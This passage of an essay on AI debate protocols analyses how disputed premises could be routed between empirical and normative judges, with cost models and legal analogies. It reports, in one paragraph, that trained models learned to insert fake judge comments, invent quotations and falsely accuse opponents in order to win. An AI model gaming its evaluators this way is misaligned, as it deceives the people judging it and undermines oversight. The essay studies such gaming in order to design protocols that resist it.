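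Whether it is worse to send a factual premise to the normative judge or a normative premise to the empirical judge depends on the premise. Another study can reveal a wrong ruling on a fact, whereas no study will show that an empirical judge chose the acceptable level of risk. This is a reason to worry more about hidden value judgements. But some factual mistakes do harm before anyone can correct them, which is a reason not to have the normative judge decide a premise like "the dam will hold at this water level".

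### The break-even

A simple model, not taken from a published source, shows when the default is worthwhile. Let s be the share of disputed premises that are truly empirical. Let K_E be the harm when the normative judge decides an empirical premise, and K_N the harm when the empirical judge decides a normative one.

If every disputed premise goes to the normative judge, the average harm is s × K_E. If every disputed premise goes to the empirical judge instead, it is (1 − s) × K_N. Leaving judge time aside, the normative judge is the better default when

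s < K_N/(K_E + K_N).

If K_N is three times K_E, the limit is 0.75, so the normative judge would be the better default even if 70% of the disputed premises were empirical. If the two harms are equal, the limit is 0.5.

The normative judge also takes longer, at 45 minutes compared with 30 in the pesticide debate. With both harms measured in judge time, the condition becomes

s < (K_N − (c_N − c_E))/(K_E + K_N).

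When the harms K_E and K_N are 100 and 300 minutes, the extra hearing time lowers the limit only from 0.75 to 0.71. On a minor premise, where the harms are 10 and 30 minutes, it lowers the limit from 0.75 to 0.38. The model leaves out mixed premises, which the debaters would do better to split.

A designer could estimate s by asking several careful people to label a sample of disputed premises. But the estimate could be badly wrong if the sample came from debaters who had not yet trained under the default.

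### How debaters would respond to the default

With a meta-judge who is right 80% of the time, a groundless challenge in the pesticide debate is worth 0.04 to the challenger. Under the default, every challenge to the label "empirical" succeeds, so a groundless one is worth the full routing gain of 0.20. A penalty for groundless challenges can't help, because the default involves no ruling and so there is no losing challenger to penalize. A flat fee on every challenge would deter valid and groundless challenges equally, since both are worth 0.20.

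The asserter can use the default too. If its factual case is weak, it can label an empirical premise "normative", and the premise will go to the normative judge even if the opponent objects. Either debater can therefore keep any premise away from the empirical judge. Since the debate is zero-sum, one of them will want to do so whenever the choice of judge matters. If both debaters can predict the judges well, the empirical judge will hear only premises for which the choice makes no difference, so the result will in effect be an ordinary debate with a normative judge.

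As an invented example, suppose a set of debates contains 300 premises on which the choice of judge matters, 240 of them empirical and 60 normative. Before the debaters have learned to use the default, they dispute the labels of 40 empirical premises and all 60 normative ones. The empirical share of disputed premises, s, is then 0.40, well below the break-even of 0.75. If sending a premise to the wrong judge does 100 minutes of harm when the premise is empirical and 300 when it is normative, the normative default does 4,000 minutes of harm and the empirical default would do 18,000.

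Once the debaters have learned, all 240 empirical premises go to the normative judge. The share of empirical premises is now 0.80, and the harm has risen to 24,000 minutes, so the default that looked much better than the alternative is worse. A designer should therefore calculate s from all the premises on which the choice of judge matters, including those whose labels nobody currently disputes.

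Trained models can pick up a rewarding trick quickly. When Kenton and colleagues trained a solver without a critic, it learned to insert fake comments attributed to the judge or a critic. It did this about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete, and almost always by 60%. In other runs, with a weaker judge, trained critics invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. Those tricks worked only if they fooled the judge, so an objection that succeeds automatically should be easier to learn.

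### Facebook's exemption for opinion

Facebook's fact-checking programme shows how an "opinion" label can protect a claim. Outside organisations checked posts for the company, and a rating of "false" added a warning and reduced a post's reach, but opinion was exempt. Facebook itself decided what counted as opinion, according to a news article whose revisions News Sniffer tracked.

In August 2019, the *Washington Examiner* published an article attacking climate models, written by two members of the CO2 Coalition, a group that argues against alarm over rising carbon dioxide. Five scientists reviewed it for the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback, which rated it false. Popular Information's *Facebook creates fact-checking exemption for climate deniers* reports that the reviewers objected to false factual claims and selective use of data. The coalition complained to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's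 chief executive, that the review amounted to "simple differences of opinion". Conservative Daily News (2019) reported the two writers' view that Facebook was using the reviewers as a weapon against free speech.

Facebook removed the rating that September. It had found that the article was opinion and so not eligible for fact-checking, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Exposed by CMD. The decision drew wider attention the next summer, after *How CO2 boosters' op-ed slipped by Facebook fact-checkers* (Waldman, 2020) described how the coalition had got round the review. By then the coalition had announced it would use the exemption again. Scientific American's *Climate Denial Spreads on Facebook as Scientists Face Restrictions* reports that the new label let the group resume promoting its claims on the site, and EcoWatch says the group's later advertisements received more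 than 50,000 impressions.

A group of senators led by Elizabeth Warren wrote to Zuckerberg to protest (The Japan Times, 2021). In January 2025 Facebook's parent company, Meta, announced that it would end the programme in the United States.

As the model predicts for a debater who is losing before the empirical judge, the coalition disputed the label, and when that worked, it planned to do so again. The article probably did contain some value judgements, since how closely a climate model must match past temperatures to be useful depends partly on what people want to use it for. But whether the article left out unfavourable data was a question of fact, and it went unreviewed along with the rest.

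This is a single case, and it differs from AI debate in two ways. Getting a claim treated as opinion may help a debater less, because a normative judge would still hear both debaters and might listen to the evidence, whereas Facebook did not review opinion at all. But it would also be easier, because the coalition had to persuade the company that its article was opinion, and under an automatic default it would only have had to object.

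### Opinion in American defamation law

American courts went through a longer version of the same argument. Defamation law lets people sue over false statements that damage their reputation. In the 1974 case *Gertz*, the U.S. Supreme Court remarked in passing that under the Constitution "there is no such thing as a false idea". Many lower courts took this to mean that nobody could be sued for an opinion, which gave writers a reason to present damaging accusations as opinions.

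Courts still had to decide which statements were opinions. The best-known attempt is *Ollman v. Evans* (1984), decided by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Two newspaper columnists had attacked Bertell Ollman, a Marxist professor whom a search committee had nominated to head a university department. They quoted an unnamed political scientist as saying that Ollman had "no status within the profession". The court held that the column was protected opinion, though five of its eleven judges dissented in part.

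The D.C. Circuit thought it impossible to draw a sharp line between fact and opinion, and instead considered four things: whether the words had a precise meaning, whether anyone could verify the statement, what the rest of the article said, and what readers expect from that kind of writing. It also wanted to keep opinions away from fact-finders, because a jury has no method for finding out whether someone is a "fascist" and may rule according to whether it approves of the statement or the person. An empirical judge would face the same temptation with a normative premise, which is a reason to send disputed premises to the normative judge by default.

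A four-part test also gave writers more ways to make an accusation look like opinion. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990) concerned a sports column that accused a school wrestling coach, Michael Milkovich, and a school superintendent of lying under oath about a brawl at a match. Both sued. In 1984 Ohio's highest court held that the column made factual claims, but two years later, in the superintendent's case, it decided that the same column was opinion. The court admitted that the accusation was specific and checkable, but decided that this was outweighed by the headline, which included the words "TD Says" ("TD" being the columnist's initials), and by the column's place on the sports page, where readers expect exaggeration.

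The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision against Milkovich by seven votes to two, refusing to create a "wholesale defamation exemption for anything that might be labeled 'opinion'". Writing "in my opinion Jones is a liar" can do as much damage as "Jones is a liar", and it makes the same factual claim. To check whether Milkovich had lied, a court could compare what he told the school athletic association with what he later told a judge. By contrast, a writer may safely say that a mayor shows "abysmal ignorance" by accepting the teachings of Marx and Lenin, because no evidence could prove that false.

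The protection for opinion survived in this narrower form. A local court in Washington, D.C., later noted that *Milkovich* rejected the multi-factor test but left intact *Ollman*'s explanation of opinion columns.

A designer could narrow the default in the same way. A disputed premise would still go to the normative judge, but the empirical judge would hear any implication that evidence could disprove. This would stop a debater from protecting "no study has found a rise in disease" by calling it a moral claim. But somebody has to decide what a premise implies, so the designer would need a meta-judge again and would lose the default's main advantage. Those rulings may also be hard to make, given that the dispute over the wrestling column lasted nearly 15 years.

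There is also less reason to protect opinion in AI debate than in court. American judges worried that the threat of damages would deter people from criticising public figures. A debater who loses a premise pays no damages, and the public loses no speech it needed to hear. The remaining concern is who gets to choose, and it applies only to the part of a premise that expresses a value.

### Other defaults

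A designer could choose a different default, but each of the obvious ones can be exploited.

| Where a disputed premise goes | What debaters can no longer do | What they can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| The normative judge | Get a value claim treated as a fact by labelling it "empirical" | Dispute a correct "empirical" label to avoid the evidence |
| The empirical judge | Get a factual claim treated as a value by labelling it "normative" | Dispute a correct "normative" label to hide a value judgement |
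| The judge less favourable to the asserter | Profit from vague or slanted wording | Dispute every label, so that the opponent always picks the judge |
| A normative judge who must accept agreed evidence | Get a conceded fact rejected | Refuse to concede facts, or agree on a misleading selection of them |

Sending disputed premises to the empirical judge reverses the original problem. Either debater can get any value claim treated as a fact, and the judge may decide it by instinct, as the D.C. Circuit feared juries would. In the example with 300 premises, this default does 18,000 minutes of harm once debaters have learned to use it, compared with 24,000 for the normative default. The empirical default does less harm there only because the debates contain four times as many empirical premises as normative ones. It could suit the research questions in the safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues,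 which are meant to exclude value judgements, but it would suit a debate about pesticides less well.

Another option comes from contract law. When a contract leaves something out, courts usually fill the gap with the term that most people would have wanted. In 1989 Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner pointed out that the law sometimes fills it with a term that hardly anyone would want. For example, American courts generally won't enforce a sale of goods if the written contract doesn't state a quantity, which in effect sets the quantity at zero. Ayres and Gertner called this a penalty default, because it gives the parties a reason to write down what they mean.

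In AI debate, a penalty default would send a disputed premise to the judge who is less favourable to the asserter, since the asserter chose the words. An asserter who expected a dispute over the word "safe" would replace it with a figure for the risk. The designer wouldn't need to study the judges to apply this rule, because whether the asserter labels the premise empirical or normative normally reveals which judge it prefers. Bluffing by naming the other judge wouldn't work, since the opponent would accept the label.

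The comparison with contracts fails at an important point, because a debater can't avoid the penalty by writing clearly, as a buyer and seller can by writing in the quantity. The opponent can dispute even a clear label. In a zero-sum debate, the opponent prefers the judge who is less favourable to the asserter, so the opponent could choose the judge for every premise, in either direction, just by objecting.

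One fix would be to exempt some forms of wording from challenge, such as a measured quantity stated with its units, population and source. That would reward precise wording, but it would also protect misleading averages, such as one that hides the risk to people who drink from the wells beside the fields.

The most promising alternative keeps the normative judge but requires that judge to accept agreed evidence. An older rule of defamation law, called fair comment, worked similarly. As the U.S. Supreme Court describes it in *Milkovich*, the rule protected honest opinions on matters of public interest, however harsh, only if the facts behind them were true or came from a protected source, such as an official report. Likewise, the normative judge could decide that a risk is unacceptable, but not that a study found cases of disease when it found none.

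This lowers K_E, because the normative judge is less likely to get a fact wrong. If K_E falls from 100 minutes to 20 and K_N stays at 300, the limit on s rises from 0.71 to 0.89, even with the longer hearing included. That is above the 0.80 in the example, so the normative judge would again be the better default. The routing gain should also shrink, which would give debaters less reason to dispute correct labels.

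But a debater who wants the normative judge to ignore a fact can refuse to agree to it, much as the critic trained by Kenton and colleagues mostly stopped conceding correct solutions. A designer could borrow a rule from civil lawsuits, where a party that doesn't deny a claim generally counts as having admitted it. To deny a factual statement, a debater would have to name the evidence against it, and the empirical judge would then consider only that statement. The debater making the statements might list dozens of them in the hope that its opponent would overlook a false one, so the rule would need to limit how many a debater could list.

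The agreed facts might also be true but incomplete. In *Milkovich*, the U.S. Supreme Court said that an opinion can imply something false even when the writer states the facts behind it, if those facts are incomplete. If the debaters agree on the average risk and nobody mentions the wells, the normative judge will accept a risk that it might have rejected with the full figures. The normative judge should therefore be able to ask for a missing fact before ruling, and send the question to the empirical judge if the debaters give different answers.

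## What each rule costs in judge time, and how the rules can be combined

A designer can compare how much judge time the rules take by applying them all to the same disputes. Suppose debaters dispute the labels of ten premises, five truly empirical and five truly normative. The empirical judge takes 20 minutes to hear a premise (c_E) and the normative judge takes 30 (c_N). The meta-judge takes 10 minutes to rule on a label (c_M) and is right 80% of the time. These numbers are invented. The hearings are shorter than in the pesticide debate, but the ratio between the two hearing times is the same. They may still be too long, since the human judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* spent about 11 minutes on each debate.

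### Ten disputes under each rule

If both judges hear every premise, each premise takes 50 minutes and all ten take 500.

A meta-judge needs 100 minutes for ten rulings. On average, it sends four of the five empirical premises to the empirical judge and one to the normative judge, and judging them takes 4 × 20 + 30 = 110 minutes. The five normative premises take 4 × 30 + 20 = 140 minutes. The total is 350 minutes, with two premises misrouted.

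Under the normative default, ten hearings of 30 minutes take 300 minutes, and all five empirical premises go to the wrong judge.

Now suppose that six of the ten challenges are groundless, three against each label, and that a penalty deters all six. The premises they would have disputed go straight to the right judge. The meta-judge takes 40 minutes to rule on the other four challenges and gets 0.8 of them wrong on average. The hearings still take 250 minutes, because misrouting lengthens a hearing as often as it shortens one. The total is 290 minutes.

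Splitting needs a different example, because a purely empirical premise has no value part. Suppose all ten premises are mixed, and drafting each split takes 5 minutes of judge time. If the debaters contest both parts of every premise, the total is 50 + 500 = 550 minutes. If they concede the factual part of five premises and the value part of the other five, the total is 50 + 5 × 20 + 5 × 30 = 300 minutes.

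| Rule | Minutes on labels or drafting | Minutes on hearings | Total | Premises misrouted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both judges | 0 | 500 | 500 | 0, but an unsuited judge also rules on each |
| Meta-judge | 100 | 250 | 350 | 2 |
| Normative default | 0 | 300 | 300 | 5 |
| Meta-judge with a penalty | 40 | 250 | 290 | 0.8 |
| Split, both parts contested (mixed premises) | 50 | 500 | 550 | 0 |
| Split, one part conceded (mixed premises) | 50 | 250 | 300 | 0 |

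Splitting a mixed premise takes less time than sending the whole premise to both judges if the debaters concede a part in more than one in five cases. Using a meta-judge would usually take less time than either, but whenever the debaters contested both parts, one of them would go to a judge unsuited to it.

Having the judges sit in turn saves time, as it does with a whole premise. If the normative judge accepts the value part 60% of the time, hearing that part first takes 5 + 30 + 0.6 × 20 = 47 minutes on average instead of 55. Landes (1993) makes a similar point in *Sequential Versus Unitary Trials* about civil cases in which a court decides liability before damages. If the defendant wins on liability, nobody has to argue about damages.

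### Where the ranking changes

With equal numbers of empirical and normative premises, the meta-judge's accuracy affects how many premises go to the wrong judge but not how long the hearings take. To compare the rules at different accuracies, the designer therefore has to put a price on misrouting. Let H again be the harm from one misrouted premise, measured in judge time. The full costs without a penalty are then:

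- Both judges: 500
- Meta-judge: 350 + 10(1 − a)H
- Normative default: 300 + 5H

At a = 0.8, the default is best when H is below about 17 minutes, the meta-judge is best when H is between 17 and 75, and using both judges is best when H is higher. At a = 0.6, the default is best when H is below 40 minutes and using both judges is best above that, so the meta-judge is never best. The meta-judge is the best choice for some values of H only if its accuracy is above 62.5%, and its accuracy on contested premises could plausibly be as low as about 60%. This comparison somewhat favors the two-judge rule because it ignores the harm done when an unsuited judge rejects a sound premise.

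In this example, the penalty matters more than the meta-judge's accuracy. A 60% accurate meta-judge with the penalty misroutes 1.6 premises, while an 80% accurate one without it misroutes two. The full cost with a penalty is 290 + 4(1 − a)H. Even at a = 0.6, this is lower than the full cost of the default at any H, and lower than that of using both judges when H is below about 131 minutes. But when the meta-judge is less accurate, the range of penalties that deter only groundless challenges is narrower, so the designer might not deter all six groundless challenges.

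The normative judge's hearing time, c_N, affects the default most, because the default sends every disputed premise to that judge. The default takes less time than a meta-judge without a penalty when c_N is below 40 minutes, and less time than a meta-judge with a penalty when c_N is below 28 minutes. If c_N is an hour, the default takes 600 minutes, the meta-judge without a penalty takes 500, and the meta-judge with a penalty takes 440. If c_N is 20 minutes, the default takes 200 minutes and the meta-judge with a penalty takes 240.

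A meta-judge saves less time when hearings are short. If each judge needs only 11 minutes per premise, sending ten premises to both judges takes 220 minutes, while using a meta-judge takes 210.

### Disputes that a rule encourages

So far, only the penalty has changed how many labels the debaters dispute. But debaters trained to win will dispute more labels under a rule that rewards disputes. Suppose a judge receives twenty empirical and twenty normative premises across a set of debates. If every label is correct and undisputed, the hearings take 1,000 minutes.

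| Rule | Minutes with the original ten disputes | Minutes after debaters learn the rule | Premises misrouted by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both judges must accept | 1,250 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Meta-judge | 1,100 | 1,400 | 8 |
| Normative default | 1,050 | 1,200 | 20 |
| Meta-judge with a penalty | 1,040 | 1,160 | 3.2 |

The later figures assume that debaters eventually dispute all forty labels under the first two rules, and that they use the default to move all twenty empirical premises. They also assume that a penalty still deters 60% of challenges, leaving sixteen.

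At first, the default takes 50 minutes less than a meta-judge. But each time a debater uses it to avoid the empirical judge, it adds 10 minutes, because the normative judge's hearing is longer. A meta-judge would add 12 minutes on average, so the default saves very little judge time on the disputes it encourages. The default also sends all of these premises to the wrong judge, while a meta-judge would do so with one in five.

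American courts have had trouble with both simple and complicated rules about which court hears a case. A company can often get a lawsuit into federal court if its opponent is a citizen of a different state, so it matters which state the company belongs to. In the early twentieth century, it belonged only to the state where it was incorporated. That was easy to check, but according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010), companies could choose their court by incorporating in another state. In 1958 Congress added the state where the company has its principal place of business. Some courts then weighed plants, sales, staff and income to identify that state.

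The U.S. Supreme Court objected that complex tests make parties spend time and money arguing over which court should decide a case, and that they "encourage gamesmanship". It chose a simpler test, which usually points to a company's headquarters, and accepted that the results would sometimes be odd. A headquarters is easy to identify and expensive to move. A similar test for premises is hard to find because a debater can easily reword a premise.

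Landes also concluded that making trials cheaper leads to more lawsuits, because suing becomes more attractive. Debaters lose nothing by using judge time, so they have even less reason than litigants to hold back unless the designer penalizes them for challenges.

### How little a judge might need to hear

Judge effort falls sharply if fewer premises reach a judge. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures effort by how many bits of the problem and the transcript a judge has to inspect. One debater writes out every step of a computation, the other points to a step it claims is false, and the judge checks only that step. The paper estimates that about 20 bits are enough for a problem a million bits long. If a policy debate could work the same way, it would have only one label to dispute, and a ruling and a hearing would take 35 minutes on average.

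This result assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the honest debater can always find the false step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how questions about human values would change the number of queries.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that works even if the honest debater can't tell which step is false. One debater, Alice, breaks a claim into subclaims and states which of them are true. Suppose everyone agrees that the claim holds if most published papers on the subject support it, and Alice says that two-thirds do. If the claim is false, she must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers. If her opponent, Bob, picks one of her supporting papers at random, he has at least a one-in-four chance of finding an error.

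If Alice had said that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, a single error could reverse the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. The protocol lets Bob object that such an argument is too sensitive to small errors, and Alice then loses. The sensitivity, ρ, is 4 in the first example and 50 in the second.

Alice and Bob repeat this process through d levels, and a human judges only the final subclaim. Li and colleagues prove that each run exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d, whatever Alice does, while an honest and correct Alice always wins. They also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box it can only query, because any such protocol needs on the order of ρ^d questions.

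The number of questions can still be large. With ρ = 4 and three levels, only one run in 64 may expose a false claim. Catching it with 95% probability could then take about 190 runs, or nearly 80 hours at 25 minutes per hearing.

Their result is also a reason to limit how many parts a premise is split into. If a premise stands only when all of its parts are true, ρ equals the number of parts. When exactly one part is false, a judge who hears one part at random will find the false one half the time if there are two parts, but only a tenth of the time if there are ten.

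The proofs assume that everyone agrees in advance how the subclaims combine, that Alice can solve the subproblems, and that the argument can be broken down without becoming too sensitive. They also assume that each question has one fixed human answer. With two judges, the answer to a premise can depend on its label, so the guarantee wouldn't apply until the debaters had settled the label.

Shortening each hearing also reduces judge effort. In May 2026, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* compared full debates with shorter ones that ended after the critic's first statement, using programming and logic problems. For three of the five pairs of models, debate helped the judge more than hearing only from the model that proposed the answer. With those pairs, the judge was about equally accurate after full and shorter debates and reached the same verdict 94–99% of the time. With the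 other two pairs, neither format helped.

If labels worked the same way, a meta-judge might need only one objection and no reply. Cutting c_M from 10 minutes to 5 would reduce the original total for a meta-judge from 350 minutes to 300, the same as for the default. It would reduce the total with a penalty from 290 minutes to 270.

This might not work for labels. The experiment used problems with checkable answers, and the critics weren't trained to win. Debate also helped only when the judges checked the critic's claims themselves. One of the judges that didn't benefit, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67–82% of the correct verdicts reviewed without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. A single objection could easily mislead a meta-judge who behaved like that. The wrong verdicts after a single round in Michael and colleagues' human debates suggest that replies may also matter more when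 one side is lying.

### A combined protocol

No single rule is best for every dispute, but a designer could use several in sequence and save the ones that take the most judge time for the hardest cases. Nobody appears to have tested the following protocol.

1. Skip labels that can't change the outcome. Models of the two judges estimate the routing gain. If it is negligible, the premise goes to the judge named on its label and nobody may challenge it.
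2. Try a split. If either debater claims that the premise is mixed, each may propose one rewrite and one amendment. The judges hear only the parts that remain in dispute.
3. Ask the meta-judge. If the debaters don't split the premise, each makes a binding statement of what it disputes. The meta-judge rules on the label, and the loser pays a penalty about equal to the routing gain.
4. If the meta-judge is unsure, send an important premise to both judges, who must both accept it. Send a less important one to the normative judge, who must accept the agreed evidence. Neither debater pays the penalty.

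The last step can save judge time. Suppose the meta-judge is 90% accurate on three of the four disputes that remain after the penalty, and 50% accurate on the fourth. Its average accuracy is still 80%. Sending the fourth premise to both judges raises the total from 290 minutes to 315 and reduces the expected number misrouted from 0.8 to 0.3. That is worthwhile if misrouting a premise does as much harm as losing more than 50 minutes of judge time.

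But ruling on the label first saves time only if the meta-judge is sure in more than 40% of disputes. A label ruling takes 35 minutes when the meta-judge is sure and one hearing is enough, and 60 when it is unsure and two are needed, while sending the premise straight to both judges takes 50. The human judges studied by Carro and colleagues met a confidence cutoff of 85 out of 100 only 27.6% of the time. If the meta-judge met it equally rarely, the average would be 53 minutes. Lowering the cutoff to 75 might reduce accuracy only slightly, since those judges were still right 74.0% of the time above that level.

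*LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) describes how to choose the cutoff at which a content moderation system sends an item to a human instead of accepting a model's label. The designer picks the cutoff that minimises the combined loss from missed errors and reviewers' time. In the two-judge debate, a second hearing adds 25 minutes on average, so it is worthwhile when the chance of a wrong ruling multiplied by H exceeds 25 minutes. If H is 100 minutes, the meta-judge should rule only when it is at least 75% sure.

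Before using both judges, a designer could also try a short exchange between the debaters, which might settle the label and would take less judge time. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses a similar sequence for factual answers. A model judge searches the web when its confidence is low, and passes the case to a human only if its confidence is still low after the search. The exchange would replace the web search, which probably wouldn't settle whether a premise is empirical or normative.

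### The pesticide premise, step by step

Suppose the challenger in the pesticide debate disputes the label "empirical" on the premise "residues of 5 micrograms per litre are safe". A hearing again takes 30 minutes with the empirical judge and 45 with the normative judge, and checking a split takes 10 minutes.

The routing gain is 0.20, so the protocol doesn't skip the label. But an asserter could get it skipped by adding a second argument, such as that the treatment plant removes the residue before anyone drinks the water. If either argument is enough to justify the permit, correcting one false label may not change the result, although correcting both would. The measure used by Li and colleagues covers groups of answers that reverse a result only together, and the check on labels should too. But twenty labels have more than a million possible combinations, and if a designer tested only pairs,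 the asserter could still avoid the check by using three arguments.

Next, the debaters try to separate the number of extra cases of liver disease from the question of how many are acceptable. If they contest only the acceptable level, the dispute takes 55 minutes. As before, the asserter has a reason to refuse, because a split lowers its chance of winning. The designer could discourage stalling by having the meta-judge choose between the debaters' final drafts, since an unreasonable draft would probably lose. The asserter could still propose a reasonable-looking draft that uses the average risk, which might win if the challenger overlooks the people who drink from the wells.

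If the split fails, the challenger might say it disputes only the acceptable level of risk. The meta-judge should then rule that the premise is normative, which brings the total to 10 + 10 + 45 = 65 minutes. With a penalty equal to the routing gain, a challenge is worth filing only if it has a better than even chance of success. This deters most groundless challenges, but debaters could look for kinds of premise that the meta-judge misclassifies more than half the time, as survey respondents misclassified the statement about the age of the Earth. For those premises, the penalty would encourage groundless challenges and deter valid ones. The designer would have to audit the rulings to find out whether such premises exist.

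If the debaters dispute both the toxicology and the acceptable risk, the meta-judge may be unsure and send the premise to both judges. This takes 95 minutes in total, 20 more than sending it to both at the start. A challenger could also try to confuse the meta-judge to avoid the penalty and get a second judge who might reject the premise.

Take the purely empirical premise that no study has found a rise in disease. With the earlier numbers, a second judge is worth 0.12 to the challenger, and a wrong ruling is worth 0.05. Suppose that confusing arguments leave the meta-judge unsure 40% of the time and lead to a wrong ruling 10% of the time, and that the challenger otherwise pays a penalty of 0.05. The groundless challenge is then worth

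0.4 × 0.12 + 0.1 × 0.05 − 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.028.

The designer could remove this gain by charging the challenger more than 0.07 whenever the meta-judge is unsure. With a fee of 0.10, the challenger would still have a good reason to challenge the label on "residues of 5 micrograms per litre are safe", because sending that premise to both judges raises the challenger's chance of winning by 0.24.
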